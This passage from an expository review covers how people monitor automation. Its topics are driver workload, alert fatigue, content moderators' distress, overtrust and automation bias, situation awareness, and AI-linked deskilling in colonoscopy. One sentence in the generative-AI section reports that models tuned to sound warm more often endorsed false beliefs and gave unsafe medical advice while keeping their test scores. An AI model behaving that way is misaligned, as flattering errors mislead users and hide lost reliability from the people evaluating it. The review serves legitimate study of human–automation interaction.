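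In many other jobs, automation leaves people monitoring a task they used to do themselves. A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare this kind of driving with ordinary driving in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

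The table gives their workload results in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small difference. Positive numbers mean manual driving was more demanding than automated driving, and negative numbers mean it was less demanding.

| Measure of workload | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Drivers' own ratings | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
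| Physical signs, such as heart rate | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Behaviour, mostly speed of response to a regular signal | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |

Overall, automation made no detectable difference to drivers' workload, and the interval largely excludes even a small average reduction. The behavioural tests pointed to slightly more work with automation on. Most of them required drivers to respond to a signal every few seconds, and researchers usually take slow responses as a sign that a driver has little spare capacity. But a driver who has become inattentive may also respond slowly.

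The drivers' own ratings varied considerably between studies. When drivers had a second task in both manual and automated driving, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, by 0.58. Without a second task, the difference disappeared. Automation may therefore free some capacity that people notice only when they have another use for it.

Drivers also looked away from the road more with automation on, a moderate difference of 0.51. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers get bored and look for something to do. That would fit the boredom explanation of the vigilance decrement, although the pooled studies didn't test it directly. Drivers took up more side activities in the three simulator samples, but the on-road studies found no clear increase.

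These studies measured workload, but a driver can be stressed without a high workload. They also cover only one form of automation. Experiments that compare several degrees of automation are a better test of how workload changes as machines do more.

Security analysts have a different problem, because automation gives them more to look at. Software flags suspicious activity on a network, and the analysts decide which alerts are real. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about one every 19 seconds around the clock. The teams could not deal with 67% of the alerts, and said 83% were false. Vectra AI sells security software, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

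Analysts learn to ignore the kinds of alert that usually prove harmless. Specialists call this alert fatigue, but it is closer to a learned habit than to tiredness, and rest wouldn't cure it. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician whose screen lists signs of an intruder alongside a notice about outdated printer firmware. They propose a system that would estimate how busy the crew is from information such as the submarine's depth and the number of vessels nearby, and hold back minor alerts at busy times.

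The researchers have not tested the system or measured any technician's stress. They warn that a technician who sees fewer alerts may begin to approve the program's decisions without thinking. They argue plausibly that automated alerts can overload the people who check them, but the evidence that such work is stressful still comes mainly from vigilance experiments.

### What helps

Breaks are the best-supported way to limit the decline in detection. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove it. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it. Mackworth's volunteers also did better when told how well they were doing, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. These results come from simple laboratory detection tasks, so they are weaker evidence about stress or reading. Feedback is also harder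 to give in a document review because someone has to know the right answer, though supervisors can provide some by rereading a sample.

Rotation applies the same idea to a group, with people taking turns keeping watch. The survey by Spence and DeMarco indirectly supports rotation for moderators. If daily exposure causes the extra distress, a rota that gave each person disturbing material only once a week might prevent much of it. But more people would have to see the material, and the survey didn't follow anyone whose schedule had changed.

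Evidence for counselling and training is weaker. Moderators who used their company's wellbeing services reported fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators whose employer, TaskUs, offered them resilience training. Their secondary trauma stayed about level over roughly a year, while burnout rose slightly. The researchers all worked for TaskUs, and the study had no comparison group. Only 131 moderators had results at the last stage. If the most distressed had left by then, average secondary trauma could have stayed level even if the training had no effect.

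Some platforms let moderators blur images or turn them grey. Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to judge the same 32 images, most of them disturbing, in normal, blurred or grey form. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often the images came back to mind soon afterwards. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the hidden details. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and mood and anxiety changed by similar amounts in those who chose blurred or grey images and in everyone else.

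Few of the participants had worked as moderators, and the first experiment took about 35 minutes, so neither result rules out a benefit over months of work. In an earlier trial, working moderators had more positive feelings after two weeks of viewing greyscale images and fewer after two weeks of viewing blurred ones. Neither change affected their negative feelings. The moderators had all worked with normal images first, so they may have expected the change to help.

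A program that removes an image before anyone sees it prevents the exposure, but the platform then has to accept the program's decision without a person checking it.

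## Overtrust in automated results

Accepting a program's decision without checking it is often sensible, because a program saves little work if someone has to check every decision. It becomes overtrust when a person relies on the program more than its reliability in that case warrants. Whether this has happened depends on what else the person could have done and how much effort it would have taken.

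Suppose a clerk is wondering whether to check a mark that a program has put on a document. Let *p* be the chance that the mark is right, given everything she can know about the document and the program. Let *q* be the chance that she will have the right answer after checking, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If the program is right 90% of the time on documents like this one and a reviewer would be right 95% of the time, her checking results in one fewer mistake per 20 documents. If each check takes a minute, checking saves time overall when a mistake would waste more than 20 minutes. If the program is right 97% of the time and she would still be right only 95% of the time, she should leave the program's mark alone even if checking takes no time.

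The program's average accuracy can be a poor guide to *p*. The legal office's search, which returned 200 of 10,000 documents, sorted 98.6% of the collection correctly. But only 40% of the documents it returned were relevant, so a lawyer who sent all 200 to the other side because of the 98.6% figure would be overtrusting the search. Its exclusions were far more reliable. A clerk reading the excluded documents at random would need about eight hours to find one that the search had missed. Checking them is therefore worthwhile only if finding a missed document is worth more than eight hours of a clerk's time, which it easily might be in a large lawsuit.

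### Complacency, automation bias and disuse

Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. A supervisor who checks only one in a thousand of a machine's results is complacent if mistakes are common and serious. Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. A clerk shows this bias if she accepts a program's label of "not relevant" for an email whose subject line names the product in dispute. Complacency is always overtrust, and automation bias usually is, but someone who follows a program blindly may lose nothing if it is much better at the task than she is.

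Overtrust and well-founded trust can look the same to an observer. A clerk who has checked a good sample of the automated marks and found them accurate may accept the rest as quickly as a colleague who has never checked any.

People who overtrust a machine can also make the opposite error, disuse, which means neglecting a machine that could help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from a program that was correct for 28 of 32 turns. They rejected 28% of its correct advice and followed 68% of its wrong advice. Their ratings of trust in the program correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed it, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. What people do is therefore a safer measure of overtrust than how much they say they trust a machine.

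### One error in a hundred

Suppose a program is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer accepts its marks on 100 documents without checking, but one mark is wrong. If the documents all looked alike to her, she would have had to check all of them to catch the mistake, which would have taken 100 minutes. If the mistake takes an hour to fix, she was right to accept the marks, even though one was wrong.

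It would have been overtrust if the document had been a scanned handwritten letter, of a kind the program had often got wrong. It would also have been overtrust if the document had come from the chief executive's files, where a mistake would do far more harm than losing an hour, or if the reviewer had taken the 99% figure from a sales brochure, with no reason to think it applied to this collection.

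These differences are easy to miss in hindsight. Once the mistake is known, everyone looks only at the document the program got wrong, where a minute's reading would have prevented the harm. At the time, nobody knew which document needed that minute. It is fairer to ask what rule would have led her to check this document, and how much time the same rule would have taken on the other 99. If five of the hundred documents were handwritten letters, checking only those would have taken five minutes, while checking everything would have taken 100.

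The test also applies when nothing goes wrong. A reviewer who approves 100 marks from an untested program has overtrusted it, even if every mark is correct.

### Why people check less

People check an automated system less after it has worked reliably for a long time, and checking less makes it look more reliable. A supervisor who rereads every mark from a program with a 1% error rate sees a mistake about once in every 100 marks. If she rereads only one in ten, she sees a mistake about once in every 1,000 marks the program gives. The program hasn't improved, but she sees fewer mistakes, so she may worry less and cut back further.

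Competing tasks also draw attention away from monitoring automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any engine faults the system missed. They caught about a third of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 80% when it rose and fell. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them under both conditions.

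Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Someone with three tasks can't watch every gauge constantly, and even a person who divides her attention perfectly will miss some faults. The objection is right in general, and it is the same point as the one about the reviewer's single error. It is weaker against this experiment, because the volunteers with the unsteady system had the same three tasks and still caught far more faults.

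Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an aid that announced events and named the button to press. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

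Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, and only one of these students followed none.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They were better off with the aid if every event mattered equally, but worse off if the 12 events it got wrong were the ones that could bring down an aircraft. Either way, they could have done better by glancing at the gauges, although even a glance would have taken attention away from the steering task.

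The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was about 94%, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain these errors. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. However, they reported this feeling after the experiment, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

### Three ways to follow bad advice

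Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked more closely at errors of commission. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, a program diagnosed the fault, and participants could check the diagnosis by opening two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could see what each person had looked at before accepting a wrong diagnosis.

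Manzey and colleagues concluded that people come to accept a program's wrong diagnosis in three ways. Some don't open all the readings they need to check it. Some see that the readings contradict the program but side with it anyway. Others open the right readings but don't take them in, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those had not checked it properly.

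Supervisors of a document review can use software to find files that a reviewer never opened. But if a reviewer opens a file with "not relevant" already on the screen and reads it without taking it in, the record is the same as a careful reader's.

Whole organisations can discount contrary evidence too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. The Post Office believed the software, even though a fault was much more likely than hundreds of managers turning to crime.

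### Generative AI and uneven reliability

People can more easily judge a machine's reliability on a given case when its failures follow a familiar pattern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". As of February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Such examples date quickly, but as long as abilities remain uneven, a system's success on a hard document is only weak evidence that it will handle an easy one correctly.

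Published test scores may not show that a model has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

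If participants expected the tool to work as well for them as in the demonstration, using it was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to the three groups. On average, no group overtrusted it, and those who had seen one failure bid far less than it was worth. Participants may have had good reasons to bid low, since they had to write their own instructions to the tool and some people dislike gambling. It is more worrying that four extra failures lowered the tool's value by 20 cents but the bids by only 6. People who start with a high opinion of a tool may therefore not lower it enough when it does badly.

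Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the failures occurred on simple or complex diagrams. They expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, but the bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. The similar bids are reasonable to a point, because both groups saw the same number of failures.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports clearer signs of overtrust in a different setting, where participants used an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. When the assistant gave false but plausible answers, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking the video. The rate was highest for long videos, which take longest to check. Accepting an answer to save a long search may be sensible, and the experiment made the answers false on purpose, so acceptance alone doesn't prove overtrust. But participants' confidence stayed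 at about 4.5 out of 5 across conditions, which suggests they did not realise they were taking a risk.

### How organisations shape trust

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS, a ship-based air defence system, can both track, identify and fire on incoming threats automatically, or leave those decisions to operators. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services use these systems.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misidentified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was not in automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target, which raises the separate problem of people approving decisions they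 have not really made.

Relying on Patriot against ballistic missiles could be reasonable even if the system sometimes erred, because operators had no time to check its results. That reasoning does not necessarily apply to aircraft. Operators drilled to react fast had little practice in telling the two situations apart.

The Navy gives people a larger role. Several trained sailors help identify each contact, and they can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. This did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

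The shootdown might count as disuse, since the crew acted against correct information, but they may have failed to take in what the screens showed. A few incidents are not enough to show how much policy matters. Some of the evidence for the Navy's sceptical attitude comes from a training manual dated 1991, three years after the shootdown. Still, the case shows that keeping people in charge exposes an organisation to their mistakes as well as protecting it from the machine's.

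### What reduces overtrust

Adding a second person did not reduce errors when Skitka tested this safeguard on the same flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Pairs missed as many unannounced events as individuals and followed as many wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students they must verify.

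This is consistent with the evidence for having two people screen medical studies, because those screeners work separately. The students in a pair saw the same prompt at the same moment, and each could leave the checking to the other. A second reviewer who sees the program's mark, or the first reviewer's, gives less protection against errors than one who sees neither.

Another idea is to show users a confidence figure with each piece of advice. In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues did this for half of 56 students. It had no detectable effect on how often they followed the advice or how far apart the ships passed. The figures may have been too similar to be useful, since they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the program's real accuracy ranged from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest.

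That can't be the whole explanation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label saying whether the advice was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant the advice had a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. Again, the labels had no overall benefit. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more wrong advice (74%, against 64% for "highly") but accepted less correct advice (87%, against 91%). The labels changed how cautious students were without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

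If students had accepted all the program's "highly" confident advice and ignored the rest, they could have expected to choose correctly about 86% of the time. With the confidence labels and the plainer of two displays, they chose correctly about 83% of the time, roughly the same as in practice rounds without the program.

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested transparency, or showing people how a machine reached its advice. The fuller display showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so a careful student could spot a condition the program had missed. For both remedies, the table gives the result without the remedy first, then the result with it.

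| Remedy | Study | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | Tatasciore and colleagues | 88% → 89% | 27% → 28% |
| Confidence figures | Pharmer and colleagues | 75% → 76% | 51% → 61% (not significant) |
| Fuller display | Tatasciore and colleagues | 86% → 91% | 28% → 27% |

The fuller display led to about four more correct decisions in every hundred, almost entirely because students accepted more good advice, so it reduced disuse but not overtrust. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports the same pattern, with acceptance of correct advice rising from 88% to 94% and no overall change in the rejection of wrong advice. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, explanations raised people's trust in an aid but not how often they followed it, and they followed it 71% of the time when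 it was wrong.

This may help explain why reviews of transparency disagree. Pharmer and colleagues cite a pooled analysis that found a large average gain in accuracy, while *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an earlier review in which more transparency did not consistently improve performance. When an aid is usually right, average accuracy can rise just because people accept its advice more often.

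Explaining a program before people use it looks more promising, though the evidence is limited. The 72 students in the first ship experiment knew that the program took the rules of navigation into account. They followed 61% of its correct advice to turn against the usual rule, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment where the program ignored the rules. They also followed less of its wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%. But these were separate experiments with somewhat different programs, and the ships ended up no safer overall.

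According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. If a program highlights the sentence that led it to mark a document relevant, a clerk can check the mark in seconds. The program has no such sentence to highlight in a document it marks irrelevant, so explanations help least with relevant documents that it misses. Wording can also help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people are less likely to accept wrong answers that begin with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing.

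Another way to reduce overreliance listed in *Trusting the Tool* is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's answer. This prevents that answer from shaping their first reading, but it takes as much human work as having no machine, so a large review can use it only on a sample.

Training has somewhat reduced errors of commission. In the crew study, students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce errors of omission.

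People may learn more from seeing a program fail than from being warned that it can. In the earlier life-support experiments, participants who had never seen the program fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than reliable performance did. A supervisor could use this by adding documents with known wrong marks to a reviewer's queue and telling her afterwards which ones she missed. Some of these should be relevant documents marked irrelevant, or she would get no practice at catching omissions. The planted errors should also resemble the program's real mistakes in kind and, as far as possible, in number, because a reviewer who sees too many may stop using a trustworthy program.

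## Losing track of the situation

A reviewer can check a program's marks carefully and still not know what is in the collection. If the program chooses 200 of 10,000 documents for her, she may judge every one correctly without knowing what the other 9,800 are about. Specialists call the knowledge she lacks "situation awareness". Mica Endsley, who developed the most widely used account of it, sums it up as "knowing what is going on" and divides it into three levels.

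| Level | A pilot | Someone sifting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Notices the altitude, the speed and another aircraft ahead | Notices who wrote each document, when, and about what |
| Understanding | Realises that the gap to the other aircraft is closing | Realises that two departments gave different accounts of the same fault |
| Predicting | Expects to have to turn within two minutes | Expects the engineers' files to contain test results, and is surprised if they don't |

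A flight changes from second to second, while a document collection may not change at all, so a reader loses track less suddenly than a pilot does. The reader doesn't know what the collection contains, which themes recur or what is unexpectedly missing.

Gaps in a record are especially easy to overlook. Suppose a factory held a safety meeting every Monday, and the minutes for four weeks in March are missing. Someone who reads the minutes in order will probably notice the gap and ask about it. A program that scores each document separately has nothing to score for those weeks, and a clerk who sees only the three sets of minutes it ranked highest has no reason to think any are missing.

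### How automation causes the loss

People who rely on a program see less of the raw material. The legal office's staff read 2% of the collection. The program picked those documents for what they have in common, so they are a poor guide to the rest and don't show what a normal week looked like.

Automation can also remove feedback. A pilot flying by hand can feel the aircraft handling differently as ice builds up on the wings. An autopilot may correct for the ice without the pilot noticing, until it can't correct any further. When a clerk writes her own keyword searches and gets poor results, she learns that the staff wrote "situation" when they meant "accident". A program that adjusts its own ranking may get better results, but she doesn't learn which word the staff used.

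Finally, checking a system's work takes less thought than doing the work. A reader who marks a document herself has to relate it to what she has already read, but she can approve a mark just by seeing that nothing looks wrong, and she may not even do that if she has become complacent.

Reading everything by hand doesn't guarantee awareness either. The analyst who told his listeners that the Cluster satellite programme was dead had chosen and read all his own reports, but he had stopped too early. A fair comparison is therefore with what an overloaded person would have known, which may not be much.

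### Stopping the task to ask questions

People can't reliably report how much they are missing, so Endsley developed a test that doesn't rely on their estimates. Researchers stop a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blank the screens and ask about the situation. They might ask a pilot for the current altitude, whether any nearby aircraft is too close, and which one will be too close in two minutes. They compare the answers with the simulator's records.

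The test interrupts the task and relies on memory. A pilot who can't recall the fuel level may still know which gauge to look at, which is often good enough. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and time how long people take to answer.

A supervisor could adapt the test for document review by asking a reviewer, without warning, which people appear most often in the collection or which month has unusually few emails. Software can count names and dates, so the answers would be easy to check. Questions about meaning would be harder to score, because the scorer would need to know the collection well.

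### Two experiments by Endsley and her colleagues

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. Some participants kept more control over the decisions than others. When the expert system failed, the participants had to decide by themselves.

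Low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. Participants who kept more control lost less awareness. Full automation mainly reduced understanding. Participants using it could still report what was on the screen but were less able to explain what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively handling information to passively receiving it.

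This doesn't prove that poor awareness slowed the decisions, since full automation could have caused both separately. Slow decisions also matter less in an office than in a cockpit. If a lawyer's software crashes and she needs an extra half hour to work out what it was doing, she loses only that half hour, provided she realises that she has lost track.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a simulated control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people shared these functions with a computer in various ways, and the computer failed several times.

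The results were mixed:

- When the computer carried out the chosen actions, performance improved the most in normal running. But people who had given up this function recovered less well when the computer failed.
- When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and higher awareness, though performance improved only slightly.
- When person and computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone.

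The second result does not fit well with the idea that people lose awareness whenever they hand over work. Perhaps participants had more attention for the displays once they no longer had to choose. If so, letting a program mark documents might free an office's staff to study the collection, as long as they use the time that way. The third result suggests that sharing a function between people and machines does not always combine the strengths of both. However, 30 people is a small number for comparing so many arrangements.

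### Awareness, trust and skill

Losing track of the situation is different from overtrust. A clerk may strongly suspect that a program is missing relevant documents and still not know what they are, because she has read only what it gave her. Her distrust may at least prompt her to look for them. Another clerk may have read the whole collection and know it thoroughly, yet still follow the program when it marks a document incorrectly.

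Losing track of the situation also differs from losing a skill. A lawyer who returns from a month's holiday reads documents as well as before, but doesn't know what has happened in the case until she reads the file. A lawyer whose judgment has faded through lack of practice may misjudge a document even if she knows the case perfectly, and reading the file won't restore her judgment.

Much of the recent debate about skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Commercial AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without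 AI in roughly the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

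This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, as it would if those rates had been high partly by luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

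Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI also found adenomas in fewer patients than before AI was introduced (25.3% versus 28.4%), though that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors lost more skill than the software made up for, or something else changed, such as the mix of patients.

Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget how to spot a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

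A later trial fits this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
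|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained once it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade after AI is removed.

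The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a smaller loss. The experienced doctors' result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The doctors also estimated the size of polyps by eye, which is less reliable than laboratory confirmation of adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. That is too little evidence to conclude that routine use of AI makes doctors worse, but it is a good reason to keep measuring how they perform without it.

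### Is situation awareness a useful idea?

Critics say the concept is vague and can be circular. Investigators may say that a crew crashed because it lost awareness, when the crash is their only evidence of lost awareness. Stopping the task to ask people questions avoids this problem, because it measures what they know separately from how well they perform. Researchers can then check whether the two are related.

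Situation awareness and performance are only weakly related on average. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash et al., 2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26. At that strength, differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual correlations was wide, from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness may perform no better, or even slightly worse. The paper concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

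Endsley's own pooled analysis had given a much more favourable result because of how she chose which correlations to include. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 38 of the papers she had used. Endsley had averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant or close to it, which gave 0.46. The average of all 241 reported correlations was 0.29.

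She had also given a paper full marks if it contained at least one significant positive result. Bakdash and colleagues show how easily a paper could meet this standard. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the typical number, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant. A paper that reports three such independent tests has a chance of 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%, of at least one significant result.

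Endsley selected results on the grounds that "Not all SA [situation awareness] is relevant to all performance measures". This is true, since knowing the fuel level won't help a pilot steer more accurately. A study that compares the two will find no relationship, even if awareness matters a great deal for other decisions. But researchers need to decide which comparisons are relevant before they see the results, because otherwise they can dismiss any result that contradicts the theory as irrelevant.

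The concept has other defenders. Endsley's *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), published before either of these critiques, argued that earlier critics had misread her model. Wickens's *Situation Awareness* (2015) strongly endorsed the concept and distinguished awareness from decisions and actions. A pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly, or choose well and press the wrong button. Good awareness therefore doesn't guarantee good results, which helps explain why the correlation is modest. A newer pooled analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate positive association with performance.

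The idea therefore seems useful for working out what a person needs to know, but a poor substitute for measuring how well she does the job. To find out whether a new tool helps, an office should count the relevant documents its staff find, even if they can now describe the collection better. Their awareness matters most for tasks that depend on it directly, such as noticing that meeting minutes are missing or deciding what to search for next.

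### Keeping people involved

One proposed remedy is intermediate automation, which leaves the person an active part of the task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand, with full automation, or with a computer that found and identified targets but left them to decide whether to fire. They responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, and they tracked their course less accurately by hand than with either level of automation.

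However, better awareness doesn't necessarily lead to better work. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) found that intermediate levels of automation gave people higher awareness without improving their performance or reducing their workload. Which functions are automated also matters, as the poor results of generating options jointly suggested. In a document review, it would probably make more sense for staff to write the search questions and study the results than to confirm thousands of marks, which would keep them busy without teaching them much.

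Adaptive automation changes the division of work between person and machine as the task goes on. The machine may take over when the person is overloaded and return the work later, or hand it back at set intervals so that the person keeps track of the situation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) reviewed the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and found that this approach generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. It also helped them notice failures and recover from them, which is the main reason to hand work back, but there was less research on this.

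People can also lose track of the situation each time control passes between them and the automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do several simulated flight tasks at once while software estimated their workload. In some sessions the software took over a task without asking, and in others the aviators chose whether to hand it over. The researchers, whose measures included Endsley's test, found that the aviators understood the situation much better when they had the choice.

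Displays that explained what the automation was doing, and why, increased the aviators' workload. Their understanding and predictions were better without the explanations. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, by contrast, a fuller display led students to accept more good advice. Those students made one decision at a time, so they may have had more attention to spare. All the aviators' sessions used adaptive automation, so the study shows how to hand over work but can't show whether adaptive automation is better than a fixed division of work.

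A document review can return work to staff without estimating anyone's workload. Suppose the legal office gives its staff 50 documents a day, chosen at random from the whole collection, with no marks or ranking, which take about 50 minutes to read. After ten working days, the staff have seen 5% of the collection, and unlike the program's choices, those documents represent the whole. The staff would learn the collection's common themes and typical writers. They would probably not notice four missing sets of minutes, because a random sample skips most documents in any series. To notice that, someone would have to read one series in order.

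### A proposal for intelligence searchers

*Analysis and Requirement Generation for Defense Intelligence Search* (Duncan, Miller and Borghetti, 2023) proposes using AI to keep searchers aware of documents they haven't opened. It compares existing search tools to a keyhole, because searchers see the results of one query at a time and have to piece together the rest from many screens. Searchers also change their minds about what matters as they learn more, but can't go back and reread everything each time.

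In the proposed system, the searcher and the AI would share a list of what currently matters and how much. When the list changed, the AI would recheck the unopened documents and alert the searcher to any that had become important, or that contradicted something she had accepted. If she learned of a new missile, for example, the system could point her to older documents that described it under another name. Duncan and colleagues call the result "Ambient Awareness" and compare it to the way people keep up with hundreds of friends through short updates on social media.

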